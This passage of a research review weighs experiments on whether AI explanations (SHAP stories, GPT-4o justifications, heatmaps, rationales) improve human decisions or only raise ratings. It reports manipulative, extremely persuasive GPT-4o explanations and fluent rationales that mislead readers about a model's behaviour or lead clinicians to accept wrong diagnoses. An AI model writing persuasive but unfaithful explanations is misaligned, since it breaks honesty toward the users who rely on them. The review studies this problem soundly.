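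| Which statement matches the story or chart? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you give this person credit? (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The differences on the first two questions were significant. The first was by far the largest, but GPT-4 had instructions to end every story with a summary, so participants may only have had to recognise what they had just read. The second question is a better test because participants had to predict how the model would respond to a change. They did 16 percentage points better with stories than with charts. Some of that gap could come from the cases, since every question was about a different applicant. The survey also had no group without an explanation, so it shows that stories are better than SHAP charts for lay people, but not how much either helps.

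On the last question, stories made no difference to how often people agreed with the model. Martens and colleagues take this to mean that people can understand a model's reasons and still decide differently, which is plausible. But with 68 answers for each format, the 95% interval extends about 17 points either way. Agreement is also a poor measure of usefulness, because a good explanation of a bad assessment should make people agree less.

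People's impressions of the stories were not always accurate. Most participants (72.1%) preferred the stories for speed, but on average they took 10.6% longer to answer with a story than with a chart. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there is no sign of the gain in speed people reported.

The stories can also contain factual errors. The paper's sample credit story describes the applicant as living in their own house, but the table above it lists them as renting.

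Thirty-six data scientists, who also saw the SHAP values, were less positive. They found the stories convincing 77.8% of the time, but only 38.9% felt that the stories made them more confident in their own understanding. Yet 91.7% expected the stories to do this for a general audience. Five data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be true.

### Neutral and persuasive explanations

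Unlike the credit survey, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) included a prediction-only condition and checked whether people's decisions were right. Half of the 320 participants judged whether someone earned more than a certain income, and half judged whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and details about the person being judged. A quarter of the participants saw nothing else, and the others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

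There was no SHAP table behind these explanations. GPT-4o made the prediction itself, with an accuracy of roughly 70%, and then justified it.

Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow GPT-4o more often and decide less accurately, but neither happened. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (F = 0.91, p = .44). This null result is more informative than most because each condition had almost 1,600 decisions. If people were right 60 to 70% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two conditions extends a little over 3 percentage points either way. The true interval is somewhat wider because each person made 20 of those decisions.

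People followed GPT-4o's predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with no explanation (p = .03). The increase for the persuasive style was not statistically significant, and the extremely persuasive style had even less effect. Marusich and colleagues suspect that people found it unconvincing.

An exploratory analysis suggests why following GPT-4o more often didn't make people more accurate. Reliance seemed to rise at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. For a yes/no decision, the effect on accuracy is

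change in accuracy = a × (rise in reliance on right predictions) − (1 − a) × (rise in reliance on wrong predictions)

where a is the share of predictions that are right. With a at 0.7, a rise of 5 points on both kinds of prediction would increase accuracy by 2 points, which this experiment could have missed. For the two effects to cancel exactly, reliance would have to rise more than twice as much on the wrong predictions. The results therefore fit two accounts. The explanations may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, or slightly more willing to accept any prediction, as the energy narratives did to simulated readers.

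Other exploratory results were somewhat unfavorable to the persuasive styles. About 30% of the people who saw only a prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 23% of those who saw either persuasive style, though that difference could be due to chance. People also took longest to decide after reading an extremely persuasive explanation, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared.

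The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary GPT-4o explanation adds little to the model's prediction in tasks like these, where people can already see everything the model saw. It is weaker evidence about explanation quality, because persuasiveness is only one thing that might make an explanation good, and the researchers didn't measure faithfulness. Their text analysis confirmed that the three styles differed, but it also found exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme version, which many readers would consider a fault. We can't rank the three styles by quality, so we can't tell from the results whether quality and usefulness are correlated.

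### Informative and placebic explanations

Shymanski, Brue and Sen varied the content of explanations instead of their style. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 people learned to choose the age at which someone should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to get the largest total payout. After each of ten practice cases, they saw the best age and how far off they had been. One group got only this feedback. A second also got a placebic explanation, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third got an informative one, for example that this person will live a long time and should file late to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without explanations, for a bonus.

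The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so both kinds were correct. The placebic texts gave participants no new information, unlike the placebo narratives in the energy experiments, which included a real error margin.

| Average error (years) | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

On the test, the informative group did significantly better than the placebic group (p = .003). Its lead over the group without explanations was smaller, at about four months, and not quite significant (p = .07), but it earned significantly larger bonuses than that group (p = .04). The bonus for each choice fell by a quarter of its maximum for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so bonuses did not reflect differences among larger errors. Informative explanations may have mostly helped people who were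 already near the right answer, or the two results may differ by chance. Either way, the evidence that informative explanations beat no explanations is weaker than the evidence that they beat placebic ones.

The researchers also report that the placebic group and the group without explanations performed equivalently. But they allowed a margin of half a year, which is larger than the informative group's lead over the group without explanations, so an effect as large as the one they hoped to find could count as no effect.

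At the end, participants rated three things on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the AI agent was practically the same for placebic and informative explanations, though the equivalence test was only just significant (p = .048). Ratings of how much the explanations had helped tended to be higher for the informative text, but the results established neither a difference nor equivalence. Satisfaction with the practice section didn't differ significantly between any of the groups, including the one that received no text.

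So a developer who asked users only how satisfied they were with the agent would have seen no reason to prefer the explanations that taught people something. This result supports the claim that quality and usefulness are uncorrelated, but only for one kind of rating and two kinds of text.

The other two ratings did track performance. People who were more satisfied with the practice section made smaller errors (r = −.39), as did people who thought the explanations had helped (r = −.32), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (r = −.07). But people gave these ratings after the test, during which they saw their error and their bonus after every choice. Those who had earned good bonuses had good reason to agree that the practice had prepared them well. They might not have known this before the test, so the correlations don't show that people can tell from practice alone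 whether they have learned something.

### Rationales for a model's own answers

Two papers from 2023 tested the rationales that language models write for their own answers. One tested whether the rationales help people answer the question, and the other tested whether they help people predict the model's behavior.

In the first study, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people a question, showed them a model's rationale and asked the question again (*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*). The questions came from two standard collections, StrategyQA (yes/no) and OBQA (multiple choice). Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority's answer.

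| Majority's answer | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the rationale, right after it | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Right both times | 47.2% | 29.9% |
| Wrong after the rationale | 35.0% | 54.9% |

Joshi and colleagues call only the first row "useful". The last row combines people who were wrong all along with people who had the right answer until they read the rationale, so the table doesn't show the net gain. The net gain on StrategyQA is at most 17.8 percentage points, and it would be negative if more people switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right after reading the rationales.

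How useful a rationale was to people was almost unrelated to whether the model had answered correctly or how similar the rationale was to a reference rationale. T5-Large had the highest accuracy on StrategyQA, at 67%, but the least useful rationales. They corrected people 15% of the time and left them wrong 44% of the time. GPT-3 answered only 60% of the questions correctly, but its rationales corrected people 20% of the time and left them wrong 26% of the time.

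These models are now very old, and some of their rationales contain basic errors. One described sea turtles as aquatic animals that can't swim well under water. Another dated the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s but still counted as useful, because it led people to the right answer about whether Al Capone could have read works from it. The percentages are weak evidence about current models, but researchers can still use the method to find poor rationales that help people and sensible ones that don't.

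Joshi and colleagues also tried to train for usefulness directly. They scored each rationale by whether it helped another language model answer related questions, and trained T5-Large to raise that score. The share of useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that left people answering incorrectly fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. The improvements are small, but few developers have optimised for a measure so close to what a reader can do with a rationale.

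The second paper, *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, gives an example of a sensible rationale that still misleads people about the model. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it is not hard to find.

On StrategyQA, when people could infer an answer to a follow-up question from a GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 rationale, they were right about 80% of the time. Without a group that saw no rationale, we can't tell how much of that accuracy came from the rationales.

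The researchers also had people rate how plausible each rationale was. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.01 to 0.02) with how often the rationales led to correct predictions. Different people's ratings of the same rationales had a correlation of almost 0.4, so the ratings weren't just noise. Few other studies measure the relationship between plausibility and usefulness so directly. The researchers conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more accurate about the model.

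The near-zero figure probably understates the link. It comes from comparing four fluent rationales for the same question. The researchers generated ten follow-up questions per rationale, but people could infer an answer to only about six of them, so a single answer could move a rationale's score by 17 percentage points. With scores that rough, even a moderate correlation would look weak. Larger differences between rationales clearly mattered. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, the share of correct predictions fell from 83% to 38%. As with the heatmaps that Baer and colleagues made less faithful in steps, people did much worse with very bad explanations, but the experiment provides little evidence about the differences between fairly good ones.

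Hong and Roth later added the missing comparison group. They found an overall gain of 2 percentage points, but it varied from −2 to +6 depending on how the researchers had written the follow-up questions. With 700 predictions in each condition, the interval around the overall gain extends about 5 points either way.

They also gave the task to two language models. Averaged over rationales written by three models, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model tested and 15 for the stronger one. People always had to guess, whereas the language models first assessed whether they could infer an answer, so part of their gain may come from answering more often once they had a rationale. Even so, testing only the language models would have greatly overestimated how much these rationales helped people.

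The larger recent experiments used only language models as readers, and their results conflict. Mayne and colleagues found that rationales helped, while *Would this change your answer?* found no benefit before extra training. The latter paper suggests that the difference may lie in the tasks. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own rationale was more informative than another model's rationale for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Hong and Roth's participants extracted very little of this information, and nobody knows whether more practice or better rationales would change that.

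### A welcome explanation in a hospital

All of these participants did invented tasks, mostly online. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 16 hospital staff who knew the work, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job. A prototype suggested changes to a ward's schedule, such as giving a nurse the day off. Participants accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without.

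The explanations were very short, for example "reduction of overstaffing". They were also faithful. The program chose each change because it lowered a penalty score, and the explanation named the part of the score that had fallen most.

Staff liked the explanations, making 32 positive remarks about them, 13 neutral ones and 4 negative ones in interviews and while working. But they accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Their confidence (5.75 and 5.69 out of 7) and their answers to questionnaires about trust, explainability and user experience also hardly differed.

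With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a suggestion. It also can't show whether the explanations were useful, because nobody scored the suggestions as good or bad. If the explanations had helped planners accept more good suggestions and fewer bad ones, the average might not have changed.

Eye tracking showed that, with explanations, the share of time participants spent looking at the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%, while the share they spent on the schedule itself fell from 73% to 65%. Rollwagen and colleagues think that the explanations replaced checking, and that people treated them as reassurance instead of evidence, much like placebic explanations. That may be right, but more text in one part of the screen will draw attention away from the rest however people use it. Planners who had learned the reason for a change might also have needed less time to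 find that change in the schedule. The study had no group with placebic explanations, which could have helped to separate these possibilities.

### Why ratings might rise without any benefit

The idea of a placebic explanation comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz's 1978 paper, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. In their best-known experiment, someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. An empty reason, such as having to make copies, worked about as well as a real one when the favour was small, but not when it was larger. The psychologists proposed that people notice whether a reason is given, but consider its content only when something prompts them to.

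The photocopier experiment measured whether people would do a stranger a favour, not whether they were satisfied with an explanation or thought they understood it. Its result might still apply to someone who spends five seconds on a story about a misclassified lighthouse. But the result for larger favours suggests that empty explanations should lose their effect when a decision matters, such as one about a loan or a hospital schedule.

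Experiments with AI systems have had mixed results. According to the review in *Beyond Satisfaction*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that placebic explanations raised trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real ones did. Liu (2021) found that placebic explanations raised trust only when people believed the explanation came from a human.

In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), Łajewska, Spina and colleagues had 160 people rate answers from a search assistant. Some answers came with notes on their source, the system's confidence and possible limitations, and the researchers deliberately made some of these notes flawed. People rated answers with flawed notes as less useful. They noticed when the system's stated confidence didn't match their own, but not when a warning about limitations was irrelevant. Flaws in the answer itself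 seemed to make no difference to these ratings. People may be able to spot a bad explanation only when they have something to compare it with. The study collected only ratings, so it can't show whether the notes helped anyone judge the answers.

Another possible cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. It usually shows when they have to use or explain what they know. *Beyond Satisfaction* cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues (2021), in which people read explanations of a model's individual predictions and rated how well they understood the model, then lowered their ratings after a test of that understanding. In the bird experiments by Kim and colleagues, ratings also fell slightly after people learned their scores.

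The overestimate has the best support of these causes, because the same people changed their minds after a test. That doesn't show that a well-written explanation creates a larger illusion than a clumsy one or no explanation at all. The inattention that Langer and her colleagues described is still only a proposed cause in the case of written AI explanations. To test it, researchers would have to vary how closely people read, for instance by making them restate the explanation before rating it, and none of the experiments above did that.

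Some of the gap may come from the wording of the questionnaire rather than from people's psychology. One satisfaction statement in the Social Security experiment was "I enjoyed the AI agent", and a person can truthfully agree with that after learning nothing. The timing of the questionnaire matters too. Martens and colleagues asked for opinions without telling people how many questions they had got right, whereas the Social Security participants had just seen their results. If people correct their opinions once they see how they did, a questionnaire given after a scored test should be a better guide to usefulness than one given straight after the explanation, although by then the researcher already has the test scores.

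## Explanations attached to wrong advice

Explanations made no clear difference to average accuracy in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, but an average can hide a benefit when the AI's advice is right and harm when it is wrong. Medical researchers call this harm the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice makes people trust an AI when they shouldn't (*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*).

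### When more acceptance helps

Suppose that an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, and that anyone who rejects wrong advice gives the correct answer. If the model is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy changes by

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6 points

If the model is right 40% of the time, the same explanation changes it by

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 points

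The assumption that rejecting wrong advice leads to the correct answer holds for yes/no decisions, which have only one other answer. With more options, people who reject wrong advice may choose another wrong answer, so accepting it lowers accuracy less. If only half of them would have found the correct answer, the explanation would improve accuracy by 1 point even with the 40% model.

In most experiments, the researchers decide how often the AI is right. In the experiments below, it was right in 50%, 60%, 70% or 100% of cases. For yes/no decisions, our imaginary explanation would seem to add 0, 2, 4 or 10 percentage points to people's accuracy in these four settings, although it affects people in the same way each time.

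### Good explanations of wrong diagnoses

The chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues included right and wrong advice, each with good and bad explanations. Each of the 85 doctors and medical students saw 80 X-rays, along with some information about the patient and one finding that the AI suggested, such as pneumonia. They rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. For a quarter of the X-rays they saw no explanation, and for the others they saw a heatmap, a short written explanation or both. The same classifier made all the suggestions, and 70% were right.

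Radiologists scored each explanation's medical correctness from 1 to 7. An explanation of wrong advice can still score well, for instance if it accurately describes a shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median score and give an example of each combination of right or wrong advice with a high- or low-scoring explanation.

| Advice | Explanation | AI's suggestion | Effect on participants |
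|---|---|---|---|
| Right | More correct | Pneumonia | High accuracy, especially with text |
| Right | Less correct | Aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) | Lower accuracy than with no explanation |
| Wrong | More correct | Bleeding in the lungs | More of them agreed with the AI |
| Wrong | Less correct | Collapsed lung tissue | More of them noticed the error |

Across all the X-rays, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. Each condition had about 1,700 decisions, enough to detect a difference of very roughly 3 or 4 percentage points.

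Kayser and colleagues found larger differences when they separated cases by whether the explanation's correctness matched that of the advice. They call an explanation insightful if it does, meaning a better explanation of right advice or a worse explanation of wrong advice. For these cases, they used a statistical model to estimate participants' accuracy at 76.5% with text alone. Based on the differences they report, accuracy was about 77% with no explanation, 79% with a heatmap and 84% with both text and a heatmap. When the explanation and the advice didn't match, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and heatmaps and text together lowered it by 3.9 points, though the second drop could be chance (p = .06).

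Text alone made people agree with the AI more often. They accepted 67.3% of suggestions that came with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the AI was wrong, people with text were 6.2 points less accurate than people with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. If the text was among the more correct explanations, they agreed with the wrong suggestion 10.1 points more often than they did without an explanation. The same readiness to agree helped them when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. They then did 6.6 points better than people with heatmaps and 5.7 points better than those with both.

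The overall average didn't reveal this because the effect on accuracy would have been small. By the calculation above, if text had raised acceptance of right and wrong suggestions alike by 3.5 points, accuracy would have risen by only 1.4 points, which the experiment was too small to detect.

Adding a heatmap to the text seems to have removed much of the over-reliance. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people combined the two to work out whether the AI was right. For example, a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of the lung could make people doubt a fluent sentence. Some of the differences were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of having both text and heatmap for insightful explanations remained significant.

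More correct explanations helped people when the advice was right, which was most of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the gap, that better explanations are generally less useful. The results also count against the claim that quality and usefulness are uncorrelated, at least for medical correctness, because explanation quality clearly affected people's accuracy. But when the advice was wrong, better explanations were less useful. A developer who made every explanation sound more medically competent, including those of wrong diagnoses, could make the AI's mistakes harder to spot.

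Explanation quality had a weaker effect for text than for heatmaps, perhaps because people can see when a heatmap is in the wrong place but may miss an error in a sentence that reads well.

### What the doctors thought of the explanations

After the experiment, participants ranked the four versions of the AI. Text alone came first with an average rank of 1.85, followed by text with a heatmap (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and the heatmap alone (3.11). Participants also judged the AI to be 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although it was the same AI. A hospital that chose the version participants liked most would have picked text alone, which did worst when the AI was wrong.

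Participants also rated each explanation's usefulness right after using it. They gave higher ratings when their answer was right than when it was wrong, so perceived and actual usefulness were somewhat aligned. This may be partly because people gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI, and agreeing was usually correct. The link between ratings and accuracy was about equally strong for all three kinds of explanation.

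Among participants who correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, those who saw less accurate heatmaps rated them as more useful. They seem to have understood that an inaccurate heatmap had helped them spot bad advice. Ratings of text explanations didn't show this pattern.

Participants also spent longer on X-rays that came with an explanation. They averaged 36.0 seconds per X-ray without one, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. They didn't spend longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones.

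### Birds and similar photographs

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested all four combinations of right or wrong advice with a right or wrong explanation, in equal numbers, so the AI's advice was right half the time. The 136 participants named the species of 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation. Some participants read a description, such as "a bird with a yellow belly", and the others saw the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data. A test beforehand classified 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts.

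"Correct" has a different meaning here than in the X-ray experiment. A description was correct if it fitted the species the AI named, and a set of photographs was correct if all three showed that species. An explanation could therefore be correct even if the AI named the wrong bird.

The clearest result comes from experts who had identified the bird correctly and then saw the AI name the wrong one. They kept their own answer 57% of the time when the photographs didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time when all three matched it. As with the X-rays, people were less likely to reject wrong advice when the explanation was good.

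Part of this gap may exist because experts kept their answer after seeing a photograph that confirmed it, rather than after noticing a flaw in the AI's reasoning. When the AI was wrong and the photographs didn't match its answer, the photographs seem to have included the bird's true species about 60% of the time.

Non-experts who had been wrong switched to the AI's right answer 26 percentage points more often when the photographs matched it. Among experts the difference was 16 points, which could be chance (p = .10). Morrison and colleagues also compared the rates directly for descriptions, and found that whether a description was correct made no significant difference to how often either group kept a right answer or accepted right advice.

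Non-experts depended almost completely on the AI. They named only 6 to 8% of the birds correctly on their own, and 43 to 46% with its help. Their accuracy was about 49% when the explanation was correct, whether it used descriptions or photographs, but 43% with incorrect descriptions and 37% with incorrect photographs. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either correct or incorrect explanations were better than the AI's answer alone.

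The researchers also varied how confident the wording sounded, using words such as "definitely" or "might be", but this had no detectable effect on whether people followed the AI.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 160 people, in four groups of 40, who sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. GPT-4o gave advice that was always right, and the researchers had it write explanations that were either correct or described features of another style. Participants classified 6 buildings alone, 12 with help and then 6 more alone. The first column of results below is calculated from the published final scores and gains.

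| Help | Before | With help | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 |
| AI's answer | 52% | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 |
| Answer and correct explanation | 59% | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 52% | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 |

While they had the AI's help, people who saw correct explanations scored 6.5 points higher than people who saw incorrect ones (p = .021). The AI's answer was always right, so the higher score only means that they accepted it more often. It can't show whether correct explanations helped them judge the advice. People who saw incorrect explanations did about as well as people who saw only the AI's answer.

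There is no sign that correct explanations taught people to classify buildings. The group that had seen them did best after the AI's help ended, at 72.5%, but it had also started out ahead, and its gain was practically the same as that of people who had never seen an explanation. Incorrect explanations reduced the gain by only 2.5 points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Accuracy fell sharply once the AI was gone, mostly because people could no longer copy the right answer. Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless cite this fall as evidence of a "misinformation effect" that impairs people's ability to do the task later. Compared with the group that never had help, accuracy fell an extra 13.1 points among people who had seen incorrect explanations and 12.9 points among those who had seen no explanations.

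The evidence of harm is stronger for people's understanding of the styles. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for correctness. People who had read incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the AI's answers (p = .046) and 60.0% for those who had read correct explanations (p = .104). So incorrect explanations may have left people with wrong ideas about the styles without making them much worse at recognising them. During the main task, participants could open a reference text about the styles, which probably kept some of them from being misled.

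### Telling right advice from wrong

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, people had some ability to tell when an AI was wrong, but adding an explanation made no significant difference to that ability. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of people's accuracy.

In a staged-reveal experiment by Cohen and colleagues from April 2026, explanations also raised students' confidence but not their accuracy. When students disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if they were initially least confident in their own answer, and 35.9% of the time if they were most confident. Deciding this way makes sense only for people whose confidence is a good guide to their accuracy.

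In the larger follow-up with the same kind of puzzle, written explanations from a language model seemed to persuade people rather than inform them. People who read the explanations answered correctly 84.2% of the time when the AI was right, but only 16.2% of the time when it was wrong. For people who instead saw the probability the AI gave to each option, these figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. With 20 people per group, the difference between the groups when the AI was wrong was not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

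The same researchers got a very different result when 80 students answered logical reasoning questions about short passages from the LSAT, an American law-school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
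| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the language model's explanations improved people's answers both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Greater willingness to accept advice can't explain both improvements. People who read the explanations were also the only group more accurate than the AI, but they still answered more than half of the questions incorrectly when the AI was wrong.

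These explanations also had the highest ratings for clarity, understanding and trust, so a developer choosing by ratings would have picked the most useful version on this task. This is evidence against any general claim that ratings and usefulness are unrelated, but it comes from only three kinds of explanation and 20 people in each group.

### Checking the AI against the evidence

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants each saw eight claims, such as that a windmill never produces as much energy as it takes to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could check the AI's advice by opening the two documents it had relied on, and then chose either to use its verdict or to do more research.

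One group read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. The rest read a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the certainty, much like a placebic explanation. The table's values for sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are calculated from the paper's average rates, not reported in the paper itself. A negative c indicates a tendency to accept.

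| Text shown | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d′ | c | Usefulness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated verdict | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 | 4.70 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 | 5.12 |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 | 4.98 |

People in all three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Reasons for the verdict may have made people slightly more likely to accept it, and reasons for uncertainty slightly less likely, but the differences in use were not significant (p = .16). Each group made only about 276 decisions on wrong verdicts, so the interval for a difference between two groups extends at least 8 points either way, and some over-reliance could have gone undetected.

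Participants found reasons for the verdict significantly more useful than the repeated verdict, and in a final questionnaire they rated both real explanations as more helpful. The repeated verdict still scored above the middle of the scale, although it added no new information. Despite the higher ratings, the real explanations had no detectable effect on how participants judged the verdicts.

Warren and colleagues think that access to the documents made up for the differences between the explanations. Of the people who saw only the repeated verdict, 83% opened every document, compared with 55 to 57% of those who had an explanation. The explanations may therefore have saved people some reading without making them noticeably worse at judging verdicts, which would be a benefit that the table doesn't show.

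*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, treats usefulness as one dimension of explanation quality, alongside faithfulness and plausibility. In this experiment, however, people's opinion of the explanations improved without a measurable improvement in their judgement.

### Clinicians' ratings and diagnoses

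Few medical studies separate right from wrong advice as carefully as Kayser and colleagues did, and many don't measure diagnoses at all. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was only a survey, in which 97 clinicians gave GradCAM heatmaps high marks for clarity and trust. In another, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

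The best recent result in favour of explanations is from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), in which 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also had explanations (p = .013). Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain of 2.8 percentage points could come from better judgement or from greater acceptance of an accurate AI.

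In a 2025 experiment, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first alone and then with help from an AI. One group got the AI's predictions and probabilities, and the other also got heatmaps and scores for each region of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses. In the X-ray experiment, people also rated explanations higher when they agreed with the AI.

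The wider clinical evidence is similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, covers 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with an AI. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones, and some of the six may have had too few participants to find an effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, another review, calls for prospective studies that compare predictions with and without explanations and record when doctors overrule the AI.

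The scoping review also found mixed effects on trust, which rose in four studies, fell in three and didn't change in three. In some of the studies where it fell, clinicians lost trust in the AI after reading its explanation of wrong advice. On a questionnaire, this loss of trust would look like a failure of the explanation, although it may have kept those clinicians from following the advice.

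## Conditions under which explanations do help

Results are mixed outside medicine too. Several groups have pooled experiments from many fields to estimate how much an explanation helps on average. The experiments measure performance on different scales, so these meta-analyses divide each difference in performance by the standard deviation of people's scores. An effect of 0.5 means a difference of half a standard deviation.

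### The average effect

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 comparisons between people who saw only a model's prediction and people who also saw an explanation. Adding the explanation improved performance by an average of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that is a gain of about 1 point, with an interval from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 4.5.

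The effect varies widely around the average. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, or from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11. They also counted a display of the model's confidence as an explanation, although other researchers treat it as a simple baseline that an explanation has to outperform.

In a newer meta-analysis of three times as many articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) compared explanations with predictions alone across 7,706 participants and again found that explanations added little. Experiments with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

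Researchers often cite a third meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), as evidence that explanations don't improve decisions. It analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, and 142 of the effect sizes (38%) involved explanations. Guo and colleagues incorrectly describe it as covering 370 studies, roughly half of them with explanations. Compared with working alone, people gained 0.62 from an AI with explanations and 0.65 from an AI without them. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the two figures come partly from different experiments. For instance, researchers may have added explanations mostly to harder tasks or weaker models, which could hide a benefit.

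In October 2026 the same researchers reported a contrary result in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People gained more from the AI, compared with working alone, when it gave an explanation (p = .002). Modern language models may write more useful explanations than the older methods did, as they seemed to in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law-school questions. But this analysis also lacks a comparison with predictions alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory, and they didn't correct for the number of factors they tested.

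Explanations add little on average, but their effect varies enough that some probably help a lot. Researchers have proposed several conditions that might distinguish those cases.

### The task has to leave room for help

The two experiments on reviews that Guo and colleagues re-analysed differ in how much an explanation could improve people's decisions. In one, by Lai and Tan, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and they were bad at it. Their decisions without explanations contained only about a fifth of the useful information in the reviews, so there was plenty of room for an explanation to help.

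| Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Important words highlighted | +10 | +7 to +13 |
| Two similar reviews | +8 | +4 to +11 |
| Random words highlighted | +7 | +3 to +10 |

In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, a task that left little room for improvement. Even explanations written by experts did not change accuracy on either kind of review. Showing people reasons for both possible answers lowered their accuracy on the beer reviews by about 2 points.

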